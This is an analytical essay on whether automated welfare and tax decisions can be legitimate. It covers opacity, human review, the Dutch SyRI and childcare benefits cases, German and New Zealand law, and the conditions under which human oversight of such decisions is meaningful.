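A pure instrumentalist will reject the first premise, because she thinks a procedure with excellent results is legitimate even if nobody can understand it. Others may worry that the premise proves too much. If legitimacy required every person to understand every decision unaided, no modern government would be legitimate, whether or not it used computers. Few claimants have read the regulations that govern their benefits, and few voters could explain them. Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts to make and explain many decisions, but he sees this as a compromise they should overcome if they can.

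*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) sets a more achievable standard. A democratic community must be able to find out whether its government is legitimate, and the people in power must offer explanations that reasonable citizens can understand. Because this standard applies to the community as a whole, its members can help one another. An adviser at a charity can read the regulations on a claimant's behalf, and a journalist can ask how many benefit cuts the agency later reversed. Lazar also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an agency can become more legitimate by explaining itself better, even if it never does so perfectly.

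The demand for participation is vaguer than the demand for comprehension. It could mean voting for the people who make the rules, giving evidence in one's own case or having a human decide the case. Danaher's reasons mostly support comprehension, and they do not show that people need a human to decide their case. Parents can still participate in the other two ways when child benefit is automated, if they can correct their data and appeal.

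The second premise is a factual claim whose truth depends on the software. Some automation makes decisions easier to understand. Dutch students once had little chance of working out a grant that depended on an official's assumptions, but later students could check theirs against a detailed law. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many systems use fairly simple models such as decision trees, in which a person can follow a series of questions to the result. Researchers also have promising ways to explain individual outputs of more complex models, so critics may overestimate the problem of opacity.

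Danaher accepts that agencies could in principle use understandable software, but he sees three obstacles. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine-learning models generate rules that their own programmers may be unable to explain, and each new program interacts with many others. Abiri calls deliberate withholding "proprietary opacity" and distinguishes it from "complexity opacity", where the statistics are too complicated for lay people, and often experts, to follow. A government can end secrecy by publishing what it knows, but publishing a very complex model may not help anyone understand it. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* notes that even after technical disclosure, a court or an affected person may not understand why a result occurred. Danaher adds that when specialists call a model interpretable, they often mean that trained colleagues can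 interpret it, which is not enough for political purposes.

The second premise is therefore true of only some welfare software, so Danaher's argument is a good objection to opaque systems but not to automation in general.

### Less biased officials and unbroken rights

Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, thinks automation can make procedures fairer. Officials have biases they may not notice, so limiting their discretion may protect minorities. He also suggests that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority who could count on human officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can introduce biases when they turn a policy into code. But he accepts that any reduction in bias should be taken into account, and it is one of his reasons for not simply dismantling automated systems.

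Zarsky's reply doesn't refute either premise, since an unbiased system can still be incomprehensible. But it does identify a risk in acting on Danaher's conclusion. If an agency replaces an opaque model with officials so that claimants can understand its decisions, the decisions may become more prejudiced. Researchers can test whether this would happen for a given system by comparing error rates between groups, without knowing how the model works. The Flemish jobseeker tool that misclassified people born abroad did badly on such a test. But from a good result, a claimant could learn only that people like her have a fair chance, not whether her own refusal was a mistake.

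In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because opaque government goes on to violate particular rights of the public and obligations to it. This is plausible for welfare. An agency that uses an incomprehensible program to decide the order in which it prints letters deprives nobody of anything they had a right to, but if it uses such a program to stop benefits, claimants lose the chance to answer the case against them.

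Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. He concludes that the standards people use to judge human government do not apply to algorithms "with quite the same force". He says philosophers therefore need to develop new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate, though he does not conclude that it is legitimate.

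His question is about a political system in which an algorithm oversees government. The problem is smaller in a benefits agency, because the agency still owes its claimants whatever it owed them before it bought the software. A minister who had a duty to give reasons would still have it, even though a computer has no duties. For ordinary welfare automation, Volkov's argument makes Danaher's more precise, because a critic has to identify the obligation or right that an opaque decision violates and can then direct the complaint at the agency.

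### Why a human reviewer may not help

An obvious response to Danaher is to have a person review what the algorithm does. European law already took this approach when he was writing. A 1995 directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, contains a similar ban. Danaher doubts that review would be enough, for two reasons.

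The first is that the technology may make review impossible. A reviewer cannot assess the reasoning of a model that no human can interpret, or of a program whose output makes sense only in combination with dozens of others. A legislature could allow only interpretable systems, but this might sacrifice some accuracy, and the companies and government departments that benefit from opaque systems would resist. Such a rule would be especially hard to impose once an agency depended on opaque systems.

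Danaher's other reason applies even if the system is interpretable. Most citizens and most judges lack the expertise to examine an algorithm, so they would depend on specialists to explain it and would rarely have the confidence to challenge the explanation. Danaher thinks this would replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts, which was Estlund's original worry. He also considers much more speculative remedies, including drugs or implants that improve people's reasoning, and tentatively suggests that review might work in combination with something of that kind.

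This second reason is less convincing. Courts also depend on experts in medical and engineering cases, but each side can call its own, and a judge doesn't need to master the science to rule against a party that fails to substantiate its claims. Because these experts have to persuade others in public, they have less power than they would if they made the decisions. The first reason is much harder to answer, as a thought experiment shows.

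### Two imaginary agencies

Two agencies use the same software to award or refuse 10,000 disability benefit claims each. Inspectors investigated claims independently and established that the software is wrong in 100 cases, but nobody can explain any individual decision.

The software decides alone at the northern agency, while an official at the southern agency must sign every decision. She sees the recommendation but cannot tell how the software reached it or whether it is right, so she signs them all, and the southern agency also makes 100 mistakes.

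An instrumentalist would prefer the northern agency, which gets the same results without paying the official's salary. A proceduralist should be dissatisfied with both. If a refused claimant asks for reasons, the northern agency has none to give, and the southern official can say only that the software recommended a refusal. Officials in Arkansas similarly told a court that they did not know how their home-care algorithm worked. The southern agency may be worse, because its signed letter could discourage the claimant from appealing by implying that someone has examined the claim.

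Telling the official to be more independent would not help much. Suppose she reverses 500 decisions but, without reasons to go on, chooses them no better than chance. On average she will correct 5 mistakes and spoil 495 good decisions, raising the total number of errors from 100 to 590. She can improve the decisions only if she has information that lets her tell good recommendations from bad ones.

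The northern agency could instead switch to a simpler program that might be wrong in 300 cases but would list, for each claim, the facts it used and the rule it applied. An official would consider any objections. The agency would make 200 more mistakes at first, but if more than 200 objections succeeded, it would end up with fewer errors than before. That may be optimistic, because people who wrongly receive an award seldom complain. On a mixed account, the new arrangement could still be more legitimate even if it left slightly more errors than before, since people who lose money can see why and respond. If the simpler program were wrong in 3,000 cases, hardly anyone would want it for its explanations.

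### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch legal instrument for detecting benefit and tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The legislature gave it a statutory basis in 2014, so it had a better claim to input legitimacy than Robodebt, but the government would not explain the system. Civil society groups challenged the legislation, and the Hague District Court ruled in their favour in February 2020 (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

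When public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority asked for a SyRI project, the social affairs minister could link their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including people's housing, debts, education and health insurance status. A processing agency replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. Each indicator of possible fraud carried points, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit. The agency then restored the names and passed the cases to analysts at a government inspectorate, who looked for false positives and false negatives. If they thought someone was worth investigating, the minister issued a risk report, which could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person about it.

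The government told the court that SyRI merely compared existing records using a "simple decision tree". The claimants alleged that it used deep learning, a form of machine learning that is often hard to interpret. The judges could not establish exactly what it was, because the government had withheld the model and its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The judges worked on the assumption that the government was not using deep learning at the time. But they could not check how the decision tree worked, how the inspectorate had validated the model, or whether the safeguards were enough to prevent bias against poorer people or migrants. If the government's description was accurate, secrecy had made a fairly simple system as hard for the court to examine as a very complex one.

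SyRI also had a human check of the kind meant to solve such problems, but the court found it insufficient. The public could not see how the analysts made their final selection, and nobody told people that they had been selected.

The case concerned the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference is necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology for it, but they found that the legislation failed to strike this balance, mainly because SyRI's use was not transparent and verifiable enough. They also objected that agencies could combine so much data without an independent review beforehand. The court declared that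 the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case.

The court did not rule on whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, or on whether SyRI violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It identified a risk of discrimination but did not find that any had occurred. It neither held that risk profiling was unlawful in itself nor ordered the government to disclose the model. In its summary of the case, Privacy First asserts that SyRI violated due process and had discriminatory effects, which goes further than the judgment.

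The judges were applying privacy law and did not need a theory of legitimacy, but their reasoning fits Volkov's claim that opacity is objectionable because of the rights it leads a government to violate. Their reasoning also demands less than Danaher does. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other legal safeguards to make up for it. A government might therefore be allowed to keep some details secret if, for instance, an independent body could inspect them.

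### Human reasons or human decision-makers

Another argument for keeping people in government does not depend on their understanding algorithms. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), an essay on the American constitution, argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from within. The framers of the constitution assumed that human institutions would provide this friction. An official who refuses to carry out an unlawful order can protect many claimants, though Robodebt shows that officials may also go along with one. The argument supports keeping officials who can object to a system and have some power to stop it, but not officials who sign everything, as the one at the southern agency does.

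Danaher's argument requires that people can examine the reasons for a decision and do something about bad ones. It does not require a human in every case either. An agency can explain some of these reasons before it decides anything. *Research agenda for algorithmic fairness studies* ties an institution's legitimacy to whether it can present a convincing logic for the whole system in advance. But a sensible rule can still produce a wrong result from a wrong record, so the woman with the supposed partner would also need to know which facts the agency used and be able to take her objection to someone with the power to restore her benefit.

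If a claimant never objects to a cut in her benefits, it is hard to see what she gains if an official also approved it. If the agency cannot give her reasons for the cut, an official's approval does not supply them, and the agency should not use that software to reduce her benefits. It might still use the software to approve claims automatically, since people who get what they asked for have no adverse decision to contest. Taxpayers would want to know how often those approvals were wrong, which an auditor could estimate by checking a sample.

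## Human judgement in individual cases

An agency can give a claimant clear and accurate reasons and still treat her badly. Suppose a rule stops the benefit of anyone who misses a review interview, and a woman misses hers because she is unconscious in hospital. Her letter accurately states the rule and the interview date, and the software has applied the rule correctly, but most people would think somebody should have found out where she was before stopping her money.

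### Facts that no rule foresaw

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve "individual justice", the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them.

A rule uses a few facts and ignores the rest. This makes it quick and predictable, but whoever writes it has to choose those facts before seeing the cases. A statistical model may use hundreds of facts and still have the same limitation, because it can use only what someone has recorded. If the agency's database has no field for hospital admissions, a woman who missed an appointment because she was in hospital looks the same as a man who overslept.

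The agency could add a field for hospital stays, but next year a claimant might miss her interview because a flood closed the road or a violent former partner was waiting outside the office. Programmers can add these reasons only after someone has recognised that they matter, usually by thinking about what the rule is for. Interviews exist to check that people still qualify, and missing one because of a hospital stay is not evidence that someone no longer does.

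People also generalise, which is a difficulty for Binns. An official who excuses the hospital patient relies on a general belief that illness excuses absence, and perhaps nobody can judge a case without such beliefs. The case for human judgement can rest on the more modest claim that a good official can notice when her usual assumptions do not fit and ask another question.

Language models weaken even the modest claim, because they can respond to an explanation that no programmer anticipated. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and a human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The work would take five minutes instead of three hours. The tool could well pick up a hospital stay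 that the claimant mentioned at her hearing.

The case for human judgement rests on authority as well as on noticing what software misses. Whoever excuses someone from a rule needs the authority to do so, and should be able to defend the exception when the next claimant asks for the same. In Nevada, the referee would keep that authority. But if she signs a draft within minutes, the claimant may receive well-written reasons that played little part in anyone's decision.

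### Notice and a hearing

Due process gives a second reason to involve a person. Before *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City could stop someone's welfare payments after sending a notice and considering a written reply, and hold the full hearing afterwards. The US Supreme Court held that this was too late for people with nothing else to live on, since someone who was entitled to the money might be unable to pay for food or rent while waiting for the hearing.

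Besides the right to appear in person, recipients gained the right to receive notice and reasons beforehand, present evidence and question witnesses against them. An impartial official who had not taken part in the original decision had to base the ruling on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons for it. The judges thought written replies were inadequate because many recipients could not write effectively, and because a person who is present can respond to whatever seems to trouble the decision-maker.

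A hearing is valuable even if the rule allows no exceptions. The woman whose supposed partner was her brother, for example, needed only a chance to tell an official who he was. In *Goldberg*, the court left open whether a recipient must have an oral hearing when nobody disputes the facts, so the case gives little support for a hearing about, say, the arithmetic of an annual pension increase.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argues that automation undermines these protections. If the notice does not explain the decision, the claimant does not know what to contest, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is infallible. Citron also thinks the cost-benefit test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* works badly for software. Suppose a claimant has lost $2,000, and it would cost $200,000 to find out how the program calculates benefits. No tribunal would order that investigation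 for her case alone. If the same fault has cost 1,000 people $2,000 each, the investigation could save $2 million, but a tribunal that hears one case at a time may never learn that the others were affected.

Citron's remedies include software that records the facts and rules behind each decision, and a requirement that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on the software. These would make hearings much more useful when the agency has the facts or the law wrong. They would not help the woman in hospital if the hearing officer knew everything about her and the rule still left the officer no choice.

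### A general right to a human decision

Many governments and other political bodies have endorsed a "right to human decision", under which a person with final authority must be able to review important decisions made by an algorithm. According to *The right to human decision*, they have jurisdiction over most of the world's population, although many of their endorsements appear in ethics guidelines.

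Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, argued against a general right to a human decision in 2020, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* is one of several later discussions of his question. Huq thinks the technical limits of predictive tools should determine where governments may use them. Within those limits, he would give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one. A risk score is usually called calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the claims scored as 20% likely to be wrong are in fact wrong. One practical advantage of his proposal is that a court order to repair an agency's model helps everyone the model affects, whereas a right to a human decision may only replace one fallible decision-maker with another.

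However, a model can be well calibrated across a group and still lead an agency to cut benefits that an individual claimant is owed. Suppose such a model gives each of 100 women an 80% chance of living with a partner, and about 80 of them do. If the agency cuts all 100 benefits, about 20 women lose money they are owed, and the agency cannot identify them from the score. Any of the 20 might be able to explain her circumstances to an official in a few minutes. Huq argues convincingly against a right to a human decision in every case, but these women still need a narrower right to put their case to someone who can change an adverse decision.

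Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, despite considerable evidence that automation is effective in high-stakes fields, including public administration. Her point is persuasive where people agree on what counts as an error. Everyone can recognise a car crash, but people may disagree about whether a hospital stay should excuse a missed welfare interview, and calculating a system's accuracy requires assuming an answer.

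In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond to the general argument that machines should take over decisions because people judge badly. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is true, but it does not show that an overworked caseworker will take those considerations into account.

Officials with discretion can also be inconsistent or prejudiced, like the Dutch officials who gave young women smaller student grants. Consistency alone is a weak argument for a strict rule, because the hospital patient and the man who overslept differ in the way that matters. Prejudice is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have equally good reasons for missing an interview, and officials excuse 80 in the first group but only 40 in the second. The second group has a justified complaint, even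 though nobody is worse off than under a rule that allows no excuses. Abolishing excuses would make the groups equal only by penalising the 120 people whom officials had rightly excused. It seems better to let officials keep excusing people, require written reasons for refusals and compare refusal rates between groups, so that the agency can find out why it is turning down 60 people in the second group.

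Some claimants would rather not deal with an official. A parent whose child benefit arrives automatically can plan around it, and she doesn't have to describe her private life to a stranger or hope that he likes her. This is a good reason to automate routine payments by default, with a hearing available if something goes wrong. But the hearing is of little use to her if asking for it delays the payment. The agency would have to keep paying until it had heard her, and would sometimes fail to recover overpayments, a cost that the court in *Goldberg* accepted.

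### Germany's dividing line

A popular compromise is to automate decisions that only apply a rule and leave discretionary ones to people. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, adopts a version of this. It allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Whether to impose a penalty, for example, is often a matter of discretion. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a legal condition is met, and courts review such judgements only to a limited extent, as with some examination marks.

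Social benefits come under section 31a of Social Code Book X, not section 35a, and the two are worded differently. Under section 31a, a benefits agency may fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also consider facts the claimant provides that are significant for her case and that the automated procedure would not have found.

Under section 35a, lawyers can sort whole categories of decision in advance, whereas under section 31a an agency has to watch for unusual cases within a routine category. The second approach suits welfare better because a routine claim can suddenly become unusual. There still has to be a way to take such a case out of the automatic process. German tax returns have a free-text field for this purpose, and a taxpayer who uses it gives the tax office a reason to send the return to an official.

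### New Zealand's wider power

New Zealand has set a much looser limit. Its parliament passed the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026* at the end of May, and the main provisions took effect on 1 July. Members debated the bill under urgency, so it skipped the committee stage at which the public can comment, as Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*.

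In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency*, the social development minister, Louise Upston, says her ministry makes millions of decisions a year and that many are straightforward. *Modernising our processes* (2026), a notice from Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says the change extends automation to more "rules-based processes". According to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), the ministry also said the change would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. But the Green Party says the law applies to any benefit decision.

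The Greens are right about the law's reach. Section 363A of New Zealand's *Social Security Act 2018*, as amended, lets the ministry approve an automated system to make "any decision" under any "specified provision". A specified provision can be any part of any legislation that the ministry administers, or of a social assistance programme that has no basis in legislation. When parliament first enacted these powers in 2023, they covered only the treatment of some child support payments, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*. Section 363A makes no exception for discretionary decisions and does not rule out generative AI.

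The section requires the ministry to control the system, be satisfied that it is reasonably reliable and always have a person available as an alternative, though it gives claimants no right to choose that alternative. The ministry must also follow the standard it published in the New Zealand Gazette as *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). This standard defines discretionary decisions as those requiring judgement, but allows the ministry to automate them if it first identifies the legal risks. The manager accountable for the process may simply accept those risks. A person must review any automated decision that a claimant challenges and have the power to correct it.

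The government's description fits most of the uses it has announced. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), an official statement about the bill, lists continuing a benefit when the claimant confirms that nothing has changed and suspending it when the claimant does not respond in time. The ministry will also use automation to remove a child from a parent's benefit at 18 unless the parent shows that the child is still a dependent student. A notice of 1 July in the New Zealand Gazette, also titled *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018*, applies the first two uses to benefits for people who care for orphans and other children whose parents cannot support them. But the ministry chose these limits itself, and it could automate far more sensitive decisions without returning to parliament. The official statement records that the Privacy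 Commissioner's office remained concerned about the breadth of this power.

### Three hard cases

A state pension calculated from age and years of contributions is the best case for full automation. Two competent officials should reach the same figure, and a computer will reach it faster. Even then, a claimant might say that an employer in 1988 deducted her contributions and never passed them on, and someone would have to judge whether her account and her old payslips are credible.

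Deciding whether two people live as a couple is much harder. The test in German basic income support is whether they have a mutual will to take responsibility for each other, which is presumed if, for instance, they have lived together for more than a year. A computer can count the months, but friends may share a flat for a decade, and one of them must then rebut the presumption with evidence about money, meals and perhaps a relationship with somebody else. German courts can review the decision in full, so lawyers would not normally class it as discretionary. A test like the one in section 35a could therefore treat the decision as rule-bound, although it plainly takes judgement. In New Zealand, section 363A would let the ministry automate it.

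The missed appointment shows that a rule can also be too clear. The deadline for New Zealand's yearly benefit reviews works in much the same way. Suppose a woman on the supported living payment, a disability-related benefit, puts her review notice aside and is unconscious in hospital from ten days before the deadline. Under the 2026 Act, the ministry can extend the deadline or exempt her only if she contacts it before the deadline. Regulations can create other exceptions, but only for circumstances that already apply at least 20 working days before the deadline, when she was still well. The ministry must suspend her benefit, along with most others she receives. If she does not respond within another eight weeks, it must cancel them from the date of the suspension.

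This decision is entirely rule-bound, so under the usual dividing line a computer would make it. Having a person make it would not help her much. Section 363C lets an official replace an automated decision with a more favourable one only if the same provision would have allowed it. Since the provision says the ministry "must suspend", no gentler decision seems to be available. She could have replied in the first week, and a legislature may reasonably want people to take deadlines seriously. But it could keep the deadline and still let officials restore payments to someone who had a good reason for missing it.

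Whether a decision is rule-bound or discretionary helps predict whether software will calculate it correctly, but it is a poor guide to who needs a person's help. Legislators can make any discretionary decision rule-bound by removing the exceptions, and the people who needed those exceptions will then need help more than before.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Many officials were involved when the Netherlands applied a harsh rule to childcare benefit. From 2005, the Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settled the amount after the year ended. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

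In a simplified example, a mother's childcare costs €12,000. She receives €10,000 in benefit and owes the remaining €2,000 herself, but has proof of paying only €1,500 of it. A proportionate rule would recognise €11,500 of costs and pay five-sixths of that, or about €9,583, so she would have to return about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to return the full €10,000, although the childcare provider had received nearly all of the money. Many parents in this position had made an administrative mistake or lacked a receipt.

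A software model contributed by scoring applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of dual nationality for about 1.4 million people that it no longer needed. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Discriminatory selection was a serious wrong in itself, but the model did not set the size of the debts, and the mother in the example would still have owed €10,000 if the tax authority had selected parents at random.

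Officials also had ample room for judgement when suspicion did not come from the model, and they used it against parents. In 2014, an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of parents who used it. The National Ombudsman, who investigated complaints against the authority, reported in 2017 that 232 families had lost their benefits before officials had established wrongdoing in each case. Parents sent in documents and often waited far beyond the legal time limit for an answer. An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner later described the treatment of such parents as "institutional bias".

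Officials at the Dutch tax authority had little room to relieve parents who were told to repay childcare benefits, or believed they had little. The childcare legislation had no general hardship clause, and the country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, upheld full recovery for years. In October 2019, the court reversed its position and ruled that the authority could take account of proportionality. The relevant wording of the law had not changed, so judges might have given earlier families the same relief. In 2021, the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long. Parents had been able to turn to human officials and then to human judges, but neither had reduced their debts.

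Some staff recognised the injustice. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo advising that it had treated the parents in the childminding case wrongly and should compensate them. Her judgement of the facts was sound, but she could not order payments herself, and her superiors did not follow her advice. The memo became public only in 2020.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of a parliamentary committee chaired by Chris van Dam, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month, and the state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

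A polite and well-informed official who had to collect all of a family's €10,000 debt would have given that family little individual justice. In 2020, the Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the law, allowing the authority to depart from the rules when their effects were unreasonably severe. Such a clause gives officials the power that Palmen lacked, but a team that already regards a family as fraudsters may still decline to use it.

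## What makes human oversight meaningful

Sandra Palmen, the lawyer in the Dutch childcare scandal, could not order the payments she recommended, and a colleague who could order them might have had only two minutes for each file. An agency therefore proves little by showing that a person took part in a decision. It also has to show that the person could have changed the decision if there was a good reason to.

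Human oversight of a benefit decision is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority to change the result, is competent to judge it, can see the evidence and the reasons for the system's result, has enough time, is free from pressure to agree, and acts before the decision does harm. All six conditions are necessary because missing one can make the other five useless, leaving the official to rubber-stamp the decision.

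The EDPS briefing defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. Better decisions are a reasonable goal, but an inspector could not verify them by visiting an office. The definition also excludes the work of a reviewer who carefully checks a hundred correct decisions and changes none of them. Meeting the six conditions gives reviewers the opportunity to correct errors but does not guarantee that they will. Ben Green surveyed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people often cannot do what those policies expect of them.

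### What an inspector would look for

Authority is the easiest condition to check, because an official who uses it leaves a record. An inspector would ask for the reviewers' written powers and for recent files in which a reviewer overturned the software's decision. The files matter more, because officials may be discouraged from using the powers they have on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change a jobseeker's category, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The inspector should also check which options the software gives reviewers. If they can only choose "approve" or "reject", an official who thinks a debt should be half as large cannot enter the lower amount.

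Reviewers need to understand both benefit law and the software. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, know which data it uses and understand basic statistics. An inspector could ask a reviewer what a risk score of 0.8 means. A reviewer who thinks it means an 80% chance of fraud, when the software only ranks claims from 0 to 1, will treat many innocent people as probable fraudsters. Training should include cases that the system got wrong, since research cited by the EDPS found that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. Where nobody knows both the law and the model well enough, the Dutch draft proposes having a team review the decision.

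To judge the evidence, a reviewer needs the claimant's file, not only the software's summary. The draft describes one algorithm that treats a huge amount as a sign of fraud when the cause is a misplaced comma, and another that misinterprets an empty address field when the person's address is secret for her protection. A reviewer can spot both mistakes if she can see the original entry, contact the claimant and correct the record. An official who sees a red risk score first may make up her mind before she opens the payslips, so the draft suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer.

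DWP goes further with its model for Universal Credit advances by never showing officials the score. This seems to conflict with the requirement that reviewers can see the system's reasons, but less so if officials examine the whole claim afresh and give the score no weight. Somebody in the department still has to know why the model selected a claim, or nobody can tell whether it selects certain groups for bad reasons.

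No fixed number of minutes is enough for every review. An inspector would time some careful reviews and compare the result with the daily caseload. She would also ask who set the threshold for flagging claims, because that person may have unknowingly limited the time available for each review. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, threshold B flagged 1,780 and threshold A flagged 6,100. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, the agency needs 1,335 hours of staff time under B. If it switches to A without hiring more staff, they will have about 13 minutes for each review.

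Targets often put pressure on reviewers to agree with the software. Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but according to EDPS many approved them without a proper review because management rewarded volume. Blame can also create this pressure. An official who overrules a correct warning can be personally blamed for the lost public money, while one who accepts a false warning can say she followed the system. An inspector would ask what happened to the last reviewer who wrongly overruled the software, and check whether disagreeing requires a written explanation when agreeing takes one click.

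The last condition is timing, which an inspector can test by comparing the date of each review with the date the money stopped. Agencies that decide millions of cases often review only a sample, usually after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS accepts this as practical but warns that the harm may already have happened and that people outside the sample are not protected. An agency can estimate from a sample that 3% of its suspensions are wrong, but most of the people wrongly suspended will still be waiting for their money.

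Dutch administrative law lets an agency make a financial decision without first hearing the person affected, provided that a later objection can reverse all its bad effects. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the regulator's advice to the Dutch government, argues that the software must therefore recognise cases in which an objection would come too late and pass them to an official. Its example is an unexpected or relatively large bill, due at short notice, that could force someone into an irreversible step. The software has to consider the person's income as well as the amount, since a €500 debt might cause a poorer family to lose its home.

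### Testing the reviewers

An agency may appear to meet all six conditions while its reviewers still approve every result the algorithm produces. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, a news report on the consultation draft, describes two ways to check for this. The agency can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, and it can plant misleading data or wrong results to see whether reviewers notice.

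The first test is easy to run, but its result is ambiguous. Suppose reviewers reject 1% of recommendations. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, they may be doing an excellent job, but if it is wrong in 10%, they miss at least nine errors in ten. The agency can check how well reviewers catch errors by adding 50 fictional files with known errors. Reviewers who catch 45 of them are plainly reading the files, unlike those who catch only five. The regulator warns that an agency must not use such tests to shift responsibility for the whole process onto its reviewers. If reviewers catch only five because they have four minutes for each file, the agency has to change the workload.

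The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a request by the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens for a plan to check these tools, records that the tax office reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them and that almost 15% had none. The regulator told the tax office to find out whether the reported involvement was meaningful, rather than accepting the figure as proof. For 40% of the tools, the selection criteria came from "general experience", which the regulator does not consider an objective justification. The tax office's reply lists among the regulator's concerns that the office could not always show that meaningful review followed a selection.

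### European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition, so a claimant does not have to invoke it. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, permitted by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Benefits agencies mostly rely on a law that permits the decision, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

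Human involvement has two roles under these rules. If a person is meaningfully involved before a decision takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. If a law permits full automation, a person's intervention afterwards can be one of the safeguards. The first role gives agencies an incentive to put an official into the process and describe the result as a human decision. The Dutch regulator says that time pressure or an unclear system can weaken a review so much that the law still treats the decision as solely automated.

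Dutch law permits agencies to automate decisions that do not involve profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict something about a person. But the statute leaves the safeguards to the agencies. The regulator considers that part of the statute invalid because safeguards are supposed to bind the agency. It says the safeguards must come from other legislation, such as the general rules on giving reasons and hearing objections.

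Profiling can use a simple threshold as well as a complex model. In the regulator's comparison, software that selects everyone above a certain amount of money because people above it tend to make errors is profiling them, since it makes a prediction about each person. Applying a different tax rate above the same amount, as the law requires, is not profiling, because the software is only applying the law to an established fact.

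Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final version of the guidance on human intervention in July 2025. The guidance covers people, technology, process and governance, as the draft did, but does not settle when a system's output is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly. In its earlier advice, the regulator had interpreted "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system with consequences for a person, and had concluded that "significantly" needs case-by-case judgement.

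The EU court answered part of the first question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank used the score when it refused her credit. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. According to the Dutch parliament's (Staten-Generaal) summary, this applies even if a human takes the final decision. Otherwise the bank could say that a person had decided, the agency could say that it had only done a calculation, and the applicant would have no protection against either.

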